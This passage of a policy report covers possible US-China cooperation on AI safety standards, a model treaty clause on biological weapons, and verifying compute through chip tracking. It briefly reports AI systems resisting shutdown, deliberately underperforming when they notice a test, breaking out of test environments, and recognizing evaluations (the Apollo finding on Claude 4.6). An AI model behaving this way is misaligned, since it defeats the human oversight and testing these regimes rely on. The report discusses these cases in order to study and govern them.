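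They argue that rivals can share some of this work with little or no harm to their competitive positions, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. Their examples include risk thresholds, evaluations and some verification mechanisms. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, so this is good evidence of what experts on both sides think is worth studying, but weaker evidence of what the governments would accept. People from CAICT and from British, Japanese and Korean government institutes also contributed, but nobody is listed under an American government agency.

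### What the work would give away

Working with a rival on a safety problem can be risky even when both governments are worried about it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four risks: that the work advances dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, helps the rival catch up or pull ahead, exposes sensitive information, or gives the rival an opening for sabotage. They then judged how far each risk applied to four kinds of technical work.

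Protocols, meaning written procedures such as a company's safety framework or a common definition of an AI incident, came out best, with minimal risk on all four counts. They carry little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know, but a protocol that records existing practice may also change nothing.

Research on verification methods was rated as having minimal risk of advancing capabilities. These methods check a developer's claims, for instance about how much compute it used, and do not improve the model. The risk of exposing secrets was rated minimal to moderate, because designing checks for AI chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips. The risk of sabotage got the same rating, since a government could hide a flaw in a jointly built checking tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders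 to find flaws.

Joint work on evaluations was riskier, with a moderate chance of exposing secrets, because a good test of weapons knowledge has to include some of that knowledge. Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, posed moderate risks of both exposure and sabotage.

These ratings rest on argument rather than measurement, and cover only the downsides of cooperation. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) is even more cautious, suggesting that Washington may do better to avoid technical matters and stick to topics such as risk-management protocols and incident reporting. That is sound advice for a first meeting, but a common standard needs ways to check compliance, and if only one country develops them, the other has little reason to trust the result.

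### The objection that safer models are also better models

Critics of cooperation can point to reinforcement learning from human feedback as a good example of safety research that also made AI more useful. In this method, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human intentions, but it also helped turn erratic text generators into products that people would pay for. Evaluation research has had similar side effects, because testers who want to know the most a model can do look for ways to improve its performance. One such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some reasoning models now have it built in.

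The objection is strongest for AI agents. According to Bengio and colleagues, doubts about reliability and security are among the main barriers to the adoption of agents. A method that stopped agents from acting in unintended ways would therefore make them more valuable to businesses, and presumably to armies. An American official might reasonably refuse to share such a method with China.

But the objection does not apply to all safety research. A tool that confirms how much compute a company used does not make any model more capable. Some safeguards even reduce a model's abilities, such as filtering dangerous biology out of its training data or trying to make a finished model "unlearn" it. Even when safety research does improve capabilities, the gain matters little to the balance of power if both sides get it, or if the rival would have found the technique in a published paper a few months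 later. A useful test is whether a company that cared nothing about safety would still want the result. If it would, companies will probably fund the research themselves, and governments have less reason to share it with a rival.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced the same problem with *permissive action links*, locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In the early 1960s it shared basic designs with the Soviet Union. Americans stood to gain, because a Soviet weapon fired by a rogue officer could have started a nuclear war. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the early locks were also simple enough for Americans to explain without giving away sensitive weapons information.

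When Chinese weapons scientists sought help with such locks in the 1990s, however, the United States refused. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares cases of this kind and argues that the nature of the technology made much of the difference. A simple safety device can be shared as a general idea, and once Soviet engineers knew that a coded lock was possible and useful, they could build their own. By the 1990s, American designers had placed the locks deep in the warhead's electronics to keep a thief from bypassing them, so explaining a lock meant explaining part of the bomb. Helping another country build one also took long, close contact between experts to pass on know-how that no manual contained.

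Politics could instead explain the refusal, which came after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, in a decade when Americans grew increasingly worried about Chinese espionage at their weapons laboratories. A few cases aren't enough to separate the two causes. Still, the distinction between an idea and a working design applies well to AI. Advice to remove pathogen research from training data reveals nothing sensitive, but a list of the papers to remove would guide someone building a biological weapon. Verification devices built into AI chips resemble the later locks, unless engineers can design them to work without knowledge of the chip's internals.

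RAND also concludes from the case of the locks that a record of contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. Such contact can continue even when official engagement breaks down. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington, reports that the two countries opened a joint nuclear security center outside Beijing ten years ago and that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security (NTI, 2026). Chinese and American experts still met at the center in July 2026. Their talks maintain relationships but cannot replace decisions by governments.

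### Five candidates compared

Judged by the four criteria, five possible subjects compare as follows.

| Subject | Shared interest | Little gain in capability | Little exposure of secrets | Result each side can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Fair: any serious agreement needs them, but they remove no danger by themselves | Good | Fair: some need details of chips or data centers | Good: both can study an open design and try to defeat it |
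| Evaluation methods | Good: both need to know what their models can do | Fair: some techniques also improve models | Fair in general, poor for weapons and hacking | Good: both can run the same test on the same open-weight model |
| Misuse for biological weapons | Good: an epidemic would not stop at a border | Good for safeguards, poor for detailed tests | Poor: test questions can teach an attacker | Fair: outsiders can probe released models |
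| AI-run cyberattacks | Mixed: strong against criminals, weak where states are the attackers | Poor: tests and tools for defense also help attackers | Poor | Poor: states can hide behind criminals |
| Loss of human control | Good: companies in both countries have had incidents | Fair: better control makes agents more useful | Fair: talks can avoid details of unreleased models | Poor: a model may recognize the test |

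Methods for verification and evaluation do best overall, but they have to be applied to a specific danger. Loss of control looks like the best first choice. Neither government gains from a model that its own developer cannot restrain, so each has a reason to follow a good safety rule even when nobody is watching. Of the dangers in the table, it comes closest to having a small G, the gain from secret cheating, though G isn't zero because a company in a hurry may still skip the tests.

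It is hard to know whether the tests work. Bengio and colleagues report that when the testing organization Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. It did so often enough that Apollo concluded its results were not reliable evidence of how well the model's behavior matched its developers' intentions. A standard that relied on such a test would give both governments false confidence. Their experts would do better to compare ways to hide the signs of a test before setting pass marks.

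Biology needs a different division of labor. Each country could keep its own test questions secret and discuss only what level of help from a model would be unacceptable. The two could also cooperate on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which an attacker might need to turn a model's advice into a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues recommend such screening worldwide. It does not make models more capable, and each government could check it by placing dummy orders with the other's suppliers, if both agreed.

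### Why cyberattacks are urgent and awkward

The United States and China cannot put off working on cyberattacks until cooperation on easier subjects has built trust. New models have raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent, according to Bengio and colleagues. They estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the skill. Many researchers therefore expect hacking ability like that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which alarmed both governments in April, to spread within months, partly through open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

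Washington made this its priority before the September summit. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) cited a source saying that the United States wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed attacks and had floated asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information.

However, both governments are also suspected attackers. In 2024, American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had hidden in American energy, water and transport networks. In 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the center that keeps China's official time. Intelligence agencies can use software flaws that nobody else knows about to break into networks. An agency that reports such a flaw to its rival loses the use of it once it is repaired, and the rival can exploit it against anyone who hasn't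 yet installed the repair.

Even talking about the subject exposes weaknesses. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, one of the former American officials who defended the AI talks in July for the insight they offer, spoke of exploiting China's vulnerabilities as well as understanding them.

In May, Bessent described the aim as keeping advanced models away from "non-state actors", which Fudan University interpreted as a shift away from the two states' own rivalry and toward a threat both could agree on. This makes talks possible because neither government has to admit to anything or give anything up. But it also leaves a large gap, because states hire contractors and tolerate useful criminals, so they could easily and quietly break a promise to act against private hackers.

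Some narrower cyber work would still meet most of the criteria. Before releasing a model, developers in both countries could test whether it can carry out a cyberattack unaided, using practice networks that resemble no real target. The two governments could also help fix flaws in the open-source software that both economies rely on. Anyone can read a published fix, so neither side would have to trust the other's account of what it does. But some fixes would close flaws that the two countries' own spies were using, and neither government is likely to disclose every flaw it knows about.

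## Writing a standard that both countries can apply

American and Chinese developers already work under safety rules, but few of these rules set enforceable limits on dangerous AI abilities. A common standard would be easiest to adopt where it adds a shared test to something both countries already ask for, and hardest where it needs a legal power that one government has ruled out.

### American rules

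No federal law appears to require American companies to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, but California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted in June. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, which can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't set a safety level that models must meet, so a company that wrote a weak framework and followed it would comply.

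These frameworks began as voluntary promises. Companies started publishing them in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In each one, a company explains how it will check its models for severe risks and which safeguards it will then apply. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later, but METR counted only twelve companies that had written one, none of them Chinese. Each company chooses its own danger level, runs the tests and judges the results.

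The federal government has had its own testing program since June, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order directs security agencies to build a classified measure of how well models can hack. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before anyone else gets the model. The term has no public definition. The Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

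The White House finished the voluntary test procedure in August, weeks after AI agents broke into companies' systems, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not published the procedure by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement between the two, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information).

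This program would be a poor basis for a common standard. Beijing cannot adopt the test because it has no way to read it. It also has little reason to accept a certificate from the NSA, which it accuses of hacking Chinese institutions. The order also forbids officials from using it to require licenses or approval for models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. A rule keeping models that fail the test off the market would need another legal basis.

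A civilian agency would make a better partner for China. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers and has also tested Chinese models. In July, NIST announced a platform that will grade models on data exclusive to it, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Keeping the test data secret helps prevent developers from training models on the answers.

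The broadest American promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page text that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company should:

1. control its models during training and use, watching for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for models that hack other systems;
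2. have an internal team check that the controls work;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the other three layers.

The accord creates no legal duty for now, but it leaves open the possibility of turning these measures into law later. Trump called it morally binding.

In December the companies agreed on dates, listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). By 31 December each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place, and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they will start a month before the standards are due. The companies will write those standards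 themselves. Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026), headed "Who audits the AI auditors?", is a critique of the accord by the head of a company that sells such audits.

Turning these promises into federal law would take time. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology warns that the necessary evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors do not yet exist, and that Congress could override state laws before the federal replacement works.

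### Chinese rules

China has more binding AI law than the United States, but most of it concerns what models tell the public. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could sway public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Their services must uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical document gives the pass marks. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. Forbidden content includes calls to overthrow the state. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

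The committee behind that document, TC260, also writes China's main guidance on wider AI risks. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. The framework also warned that terrorists could get weapons knowledge from AI, and recommended excluding sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical data from training. To address loss of control, it suggested "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

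TC260 replaced that edition on 14 September 2026 with *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. The new text covers AI agents much more extensively. It describes models that refused to shut down, deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for work on shared norms against catastrophic risks, but it still names promoting innovation as the first priority.

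Framework 3.0 is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to the law professor Wen Yuheng in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Chinese guidance can also become binding quickly. Sheehan and Singer found that four months after the framework's first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to apply it, and that labeling rules were in force within a year. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests more cautiously that the regulator has been in no hurry to issue new binding law and works through these annual updates instead.

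The closest Chinese match to an American company framework came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) sets two thresholds for each danger: a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no developer should cross. The laboratory then tested models from several countries. It found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. Those models are now well out of date. The framework is not binding, but it shows that a Chinese institution can publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities and test models against them.

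| Rules | Legal force | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Law, in two states | California's in force since January 2026 |
| American company frameworks | Voluntary in origin; California requires the largest developers to publish and follow them | Companies apply them to their own models |
| Federal hacking tests | Voluntary | Procedure unpublished |
| White House accord | Voluntary | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |
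| Chinese rules on AI services and labels | Law | Regulators apply them to public services |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Too new to judge; version 1.0 led to technical standards |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework | Voluntary | The laboratory has tested models against it |

### Where the texts meet and part

The White House accord and Framework 3.0, published two weeks apart, share several concerns, including cyberattacks and models that enter other people's systems without permission. They also set out similar layers of checks. China's are a company's own assessment, a third party's check and spot checks by the regulator, according to a government researcher in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio. The American accord's are an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee.

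The first two layers are similar enough for a common standard to use. The third differs because the final check is the state in China and the company's own directors in the American accord. An American government that distrusts regulation and a Chinese government that distrusts unsupervised companies could each keep their own third layer, as long as both received the same test result.

Neither system of checks has been shown to work. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical center under China's internet regulator, said China still lacked routine professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards.

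Content control is the hardest difference to bridge. It has driven China's binding AI rules so far, as Sheehan and Singer note, and the US Constitution would bar an American government from enforcing most of it. A common standard therefore has to leave out political speech. China's testing method is also poorly suited to assessing weapons risks. It measures how often a model refuses forbidden questions, which shows how well the model's safeguards hold but not what it could do if someone removed them.

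The texts also differ on trade. Framework 3.0 lists foreign export controls among the dangers to AI's supply chain, so in Chinese usage American chip policy counts as a safety problem. If Beijing raised this in the talks, a negotiation over testing could turn into one about chips.

### The scientists' red lines

Chinese and Western scientists have already written shared limits of their own. The International Dialogues on AI Safety is a series of meetings whose participants have included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines. In brief, no AI system should:

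- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or break the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

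The list shows that experts from both countries can agree on what to forbid, but it isn't a standard. The scientists didn't say how to measure "unduly" or "substantially", and they included no test. The cyberattack line forbids models from having the ability to carry out an attack, even if they never use it, and this summer's break-ins suggest that some may already have it. In Shanghai in July 2025, the group itself asked for specific, verifiable red lines.

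The line on weapons is the best one to turn into a rule. Both the accord and the Shanghai framework mention biological risk. Trump also named biology among the areas where he and Xi had discussed guardrails in May, according to *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an article from a think tank allied with Trump. In September, Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to make biological weapons as a small first agreement for all countries, as *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported. Such a ban would add little, since the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states from making these weapons. The rule would be more useful if it placed a duty on AI developers and included a test.

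### A model clause on biological weapons

Such a clause might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

> **Help with biological weapons**
>
> 1. *Coverage.* Each party shall apply this article to every developer that trains models on its territory or under its control, including state and military laboratories.
>
> 2. *Trigger.* A developer shall submit a model for testing before it publishes the model's parameters, gives outsiders access or uses the model internally for more than 30 days. This duty applies if the developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model, or if the model scores above 60% on the public screening test in Annex A.
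>
> 3. *Evaluation.* The party's national testing body shall disable the model's safeguards as far as it can. It shall then run a trial with 200 people who have studied biology but never worked with dangerous pathogens. Half shall use the model and the reference tools in Annex B, and half only the reference tools. All shall plan laboratory work on a harmless stand-in organism. Graders shall mark the plans without knowing who used the model. If the developer intends to publish the parameters, the testing body shall first train the model further on published biology research.
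>
> 4. *Threshold.* The model fails if the share of people who produce a workable plan is at least 10 percentage points higher with the model than without it. The testing body shall pool the results of all trials of that model.
>
> 5. *Required action.* The developer shall not publish the parameters of a failed model, and shall protect them from theft as Annex C requires. It may offer or use the model only on servers it controls, and only after outside experts have tried for 200 hours to defeat the safeguards and failed.
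>
> 6. *Evidence.* Within 14 days of a result, the testing body shall send the other party a certificate with the model's digital fingerprint, the version of the test, the number of trials and the result. It need not disclose the tasks or the answers. Either party may test any model that it can lawfully obtain.
>
> 7. *Consequence.* If a developer breaks this article, its government shall stop it from releasing new models until it complies. If that government does not act within 30 days, the other party may suspend this article.
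>
> 8. *Review.* The two testing bodies shall review the tests, the reference tools and the numbers every six months. If they cannot agree on a revision, the old tests shall remain in force and the threshold in paragraph 4 shall fall to 5 percentage points.

The trial compares people with and without the model to measure how much the model helps them, which a test for forbidden text would miss. Each testing body can write its own secret tasks to a common specification.

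Paragraph 4 counts all trials together because chance affects the results. Suppose 10 of 100 people without the model produce a workable plan, and 20 of 100 people with the model do. The measured difference is 10 points, but with groups this small the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. A model whose true effect was exactly at the threshold would pass about half its trials, so a developer who could run three trials and count only the best would have about a 7 in 8 chance of passing.

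The review paragraph is meant to discourage stalling. If the numbers simply expired, a government that no longer wanted the rule could end it without breaking it, by delaying agreement on new numbers. If the numbers get stricter by default, both governments have a reason to agree on new ones, though Trump's dislike of strong rules would make it difficult to win support for this paragraph.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, proposing to halt dangerous advances in capability altogether while keeping today's safe uses. The clause above lets a developer build any model and limits only how it uses the model. A developer would therefore gain much less by cheating on the clause than on a halt, but the clause doesn't address the concern that building the model is itself dangerous.

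### Vague terms and aging tests

Disputes would start with the wording. A Chinese company might train a model in a rented data center in Malaysia through a local subsidiary, and Beijing could argue that the subsidiary was not "under its control". The two bodies could address this by agreeing on worked examples. Graders in Maryland and Shanghai might also disagree about what counts as a "workable plan". To reduce such disagreements, the two bodies could mark the same set of harmless plans and compare scores before the rule took effect. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence, pairs its treaty language with explanatory notes. A bilateral text could do the same, so that later officials could see what the drafters meant.

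Tests become outdated even when a standard is well worded. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes the field's lack of stable scientific consensus to the pace of technical change. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing.

The choice of reference tools for the comparison group creates a less obvious problem. If the tools include last year's open-weight models, each new model may add only 6 or 7 points over what people can already get, and will pass. After four such releases, an amateur could score more than 20 points higher than before the agreement, even though every model passed. If the tools are frozen at an early date, almost every new model will eventually fail, including models that add nothing to what anyone can download. Freezing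 the tools is safer, but the testing bodies would have to decide at each review whether a danger that has already spread still justifies a restriction.

A six-month review may also be too slow. *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that companies confidentially disclose each quarter how far they have automated their own AI research, because such automation could speed up development beyond what any fixed review cycle can match. Companies would report important changes within four business days. The clause could let either testing body call an early review after such a report. However, the two governments would have to exchange at least a summary of the report, and few subjects are more commercially sensitive.

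The compute threshold will become outdated fastest. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold lets through increasingly capable models. They can also train one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities, which is called *distillation*. A small distilled model might retain much of the larger model's knowledge and stay far below 10²⁶ operations. The screening test in paragraph 2 is meant to catch such models, but it works only if developers run it honestly on models that nobody else is monitoring.

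### What happens after an open-weight release

A testing body may discover a month after a model passes that its test missed a dangerous skill. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can add a safeguard or withdraw the model the same day, but one that has published the parameters can do neither. Framework 3.0 acknowledges that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that no developer can repair every copy. Version 2.0 had offered little in response beyond more assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

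After an open model is published, a government can still fine the developer or stop its next release, which may deter the next company. But almost all the protection has to come before publication, so the clause has testers train an open model further before they judge it. Other people will also train it further once it is published, using methods that nobody has invented yet. The two governments could add a three-month waiting period, during which the developer would offer the model only on its own servers. The developer would then publish the model if outside testers had found nothing serious. This would give testers time, but the developer would lose part of its lead over rivals.

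Stricter rules for open models would affect Chinese companies most, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect a commercial motive. In September, Roytburg reports, Pakistan warned the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team when it tried to defend itself against this summer's attack. The team used a Chinese open model instead.

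These arguments show that open models are valuable, but they don't resolve the narrower worry about biology, where a dangerous model can't be recalled once it is published. Framework 3.0 also criticizes closed models, because their makers design the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly check them. The two governments could therefore strike a bargain in which China accepts a stricter test before anyone publishes a model's parameters, and the United States accepts outside testing of closed models, including those that companies use only internally. Each government would ask its own industry to give up something the other side has reason to fear.

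### Choosing a venue

A *bilateral text* is the quickest way to settle the definitions, because only two governments have to agree. It would put both leaders' names to a specific promise, and if either country broke it, the other could cite the exact sentence. But a president can usually drop an agreement that the Senate has not approved, and Trump has shown little interest in a bilateral agreement on AI. According to Roytburg, he posted on the morning of his September meeting with Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed.

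Under *parallel national rules*, each country would put the same test into its own law and pay to set up a testing body. This would add penalties that matter to developers. Some experts at the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the American and British testing institutes, might help because they want common international standards, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The weakness is that each country could read the other's law without being able to see whether anyone enforces it.

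ISO and IEC, the international bodies that write technical standards for industry, have Chinese and American members. In 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization manages AI, against which accredited auditors can certify companies. They could supply common terms and trained auditors, which would help with checking the accord's own auditors. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier models and deal with narrower systems. ISO standards also often take about three years to write, and certification under 42001 shows that a company has a sound process, not that a given model is safe. ISO and IEC standards are therefore better suited to testing procedures than to pass marks that need revision twice a year.

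Wider groups of countries add witnesses and make it harder for a developer to escape the rule by moving to a third country. But each new group so far lacks the United States, China or both. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) recounts that 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July, without the United States. Framework 3.0 calls for the organization to play a full part in aligning countries' rules and technical standards, which suggests that Beijing would like a common standard to go through it. Washington is unlikely to agree. At a summit in India in February, American officials spoke of what the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls "the rejection of global governance".

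Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, but neither China nor the United States did. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits. The call may spread good habits among corporate signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but China cannot use it to hold the United States to any commitment.

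Britain's planned Manchester Compact has a better starting point, because the British government wants to negotiate it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, where China and the United States both have seats. The Compact has no text yet, but the government wants it to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. G20 innovation ministers, including China's, agreed on a consensus statement about emerging technologies on 2 September, according to the Washington Examiner. It covered subjects such as workforce training and innovation, on which countries can easily agree.

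The most credible route would combine the first two venues. The two governments would put the clause in a short bilateral text, and each would enact it through its own law. The G20 could then invite other countries to adopt the same test, and ISO and IEC could work on the procedures that change slowly. China's regulator could write the test into a technical standard and apply it to Chinese companies, though outsiders would struggle to tell how strictly it did so. Washington can show Beijing a public accord, but it currently has no power to block a release. Without a new law or some other way to gain that power, it would be relying on the six companies that signed the accord to keep their word.

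## Counting chips and finding large data centres

A developer could escape the test for biological weapons by training a model in secret. A government could do the same, with more money and better ways of hiding it. Before relying on any rule about frontier models, Washington or Beijing would want to know whether the other side was running large training jobs it had not declared.

Tracking hardware gives the best chance of checking compliance. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The chips are expensive, come from a handful of factories and use a lot of electricity. Shavit (2023) proposed a checking scheme based on these facts in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Governments would track every AI chip from the factory to its owner and list it in a directory. Each chip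 would keep a log of its work, and inspectors would examine a random sample of the listed chips. The logs raise hard questions about secrecy, but even without them, the directory and spot checks would show whether the chips are where their owners say they are.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a country declares is what the country says it is, and that the country does no other large-scale computing. For known chips, the main tool is *compute accounting*, which means working out how much the chips could have done and subtracting what their owner can prove they did. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement, could do at most about 2.5 × 10²⁶ useful operations in a year. If the owner can account for 70% of that, the remaining 7.5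 × 10²⁵ is too little for a run of 10²⁶. This calculation fails if the country has unlisted chips.

### The size of a covert run

Suppose a government secretly trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the model clause's duties for developers begin. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run would take about 7,900 chip-years. Finishing it in 90 days would require about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 American homes.

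Some of these assumptions are out of date. Developers can now train in 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses the faster rate for a very large run and allows about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. On those figures, the run needs about 16,000 H100s and 26 megawatts. Newer chips need less power for the same work. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200s does the work of about 18 H100s and draws about 18 kilowatts, including cooling, so 900 of them could finish the run on about 16 megawatts.

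Better training methods cut the compute needed to train a given model by about two-thirds each year, so in two years the same model would take about a ninth as much. A cheater could also train on fewer chips for longer.

| Assumptions | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit, 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| The same, two years later | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| H100s, 8-bit, 90 days | 16,000 | 26 MW |
| B200s, 8-bit, 90 days | 7,200 | 16 MW |
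| B200s, 8-bit, one year | 1,800 | 4 MW |
| B200s, 8-bit, 90 days, two years later | 800 | 1.8 MW |

A model trained under the last set of assumptions would match today's frontier, not the frontier of 2028, so it would probably give its owner no military or commercial lead. But if it could help someone make a pathogen, being behind the frontier would not make it less dangerous. Inspectors would therefore find it harder to verify a standard on weapons than a rule meant to stop one country from suddenly pulling ahead.

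### Listing the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a low-tech first step in which each country declares its AI data centres and the chips inside them. Inspectors then count the chips, check their serial numbers against a registry and install cameras so that none can be removed unnoticed. They think countries could set up the registry within a year. The main obstacle is political, because countries must agree to admit the inspectors. Declaring the sites also gives a rival a list of targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

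Inspectors can test such a list by checking a small random sample of the chips. If a share *q* of the listed chips is missing, the probability that *n* checks find at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites ownership data that attribute about 1.12 million AI chips to China. If China declared that many and had moved 16,000 of them to a secret site, inspectors who asked to see 210 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1,800 were missing, they would need about 1,900 checks for the same chance. Inspectors would have to visit at short notice, or the owner could bring the chips back in time.

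Chips could also report their own positions. A chip would answer signals from several servers, and since no signal travels faster than light, the delays would show roughly where it was. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a version secure against governments was at least two years away, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional location software for its customers. Beijing is unlikely to trust it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking and shut-off functions in its H20 chip. Chinese officials would probably accept a location system only if their own engineers had helped to design and test it.

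### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors need production and sales records to check that a list of chips is complete, because spot checks cannot show this. The number of chips ever made, minus those broken or scrapped, should equal the total across all countries' lists.

The chip industry is concentrated enough to make counting new chips practical. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Shavit proposes a chain of custody in which each company that handles a wafer or chip signs for it. If one goes missing, the last company to sign for it would be responsible.

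The chips already in use are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million chips worldwide to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include the 1.12 million attributed to China, and many of the rest probably belong to small companies that further work could identify. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this would still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, enough for about 60 runs of 16,000 H100s each. That margin of error is far too wide for an agreement, although unidentified owners are not necessarily hiding their chips and intelligence agencies know more than the public does.

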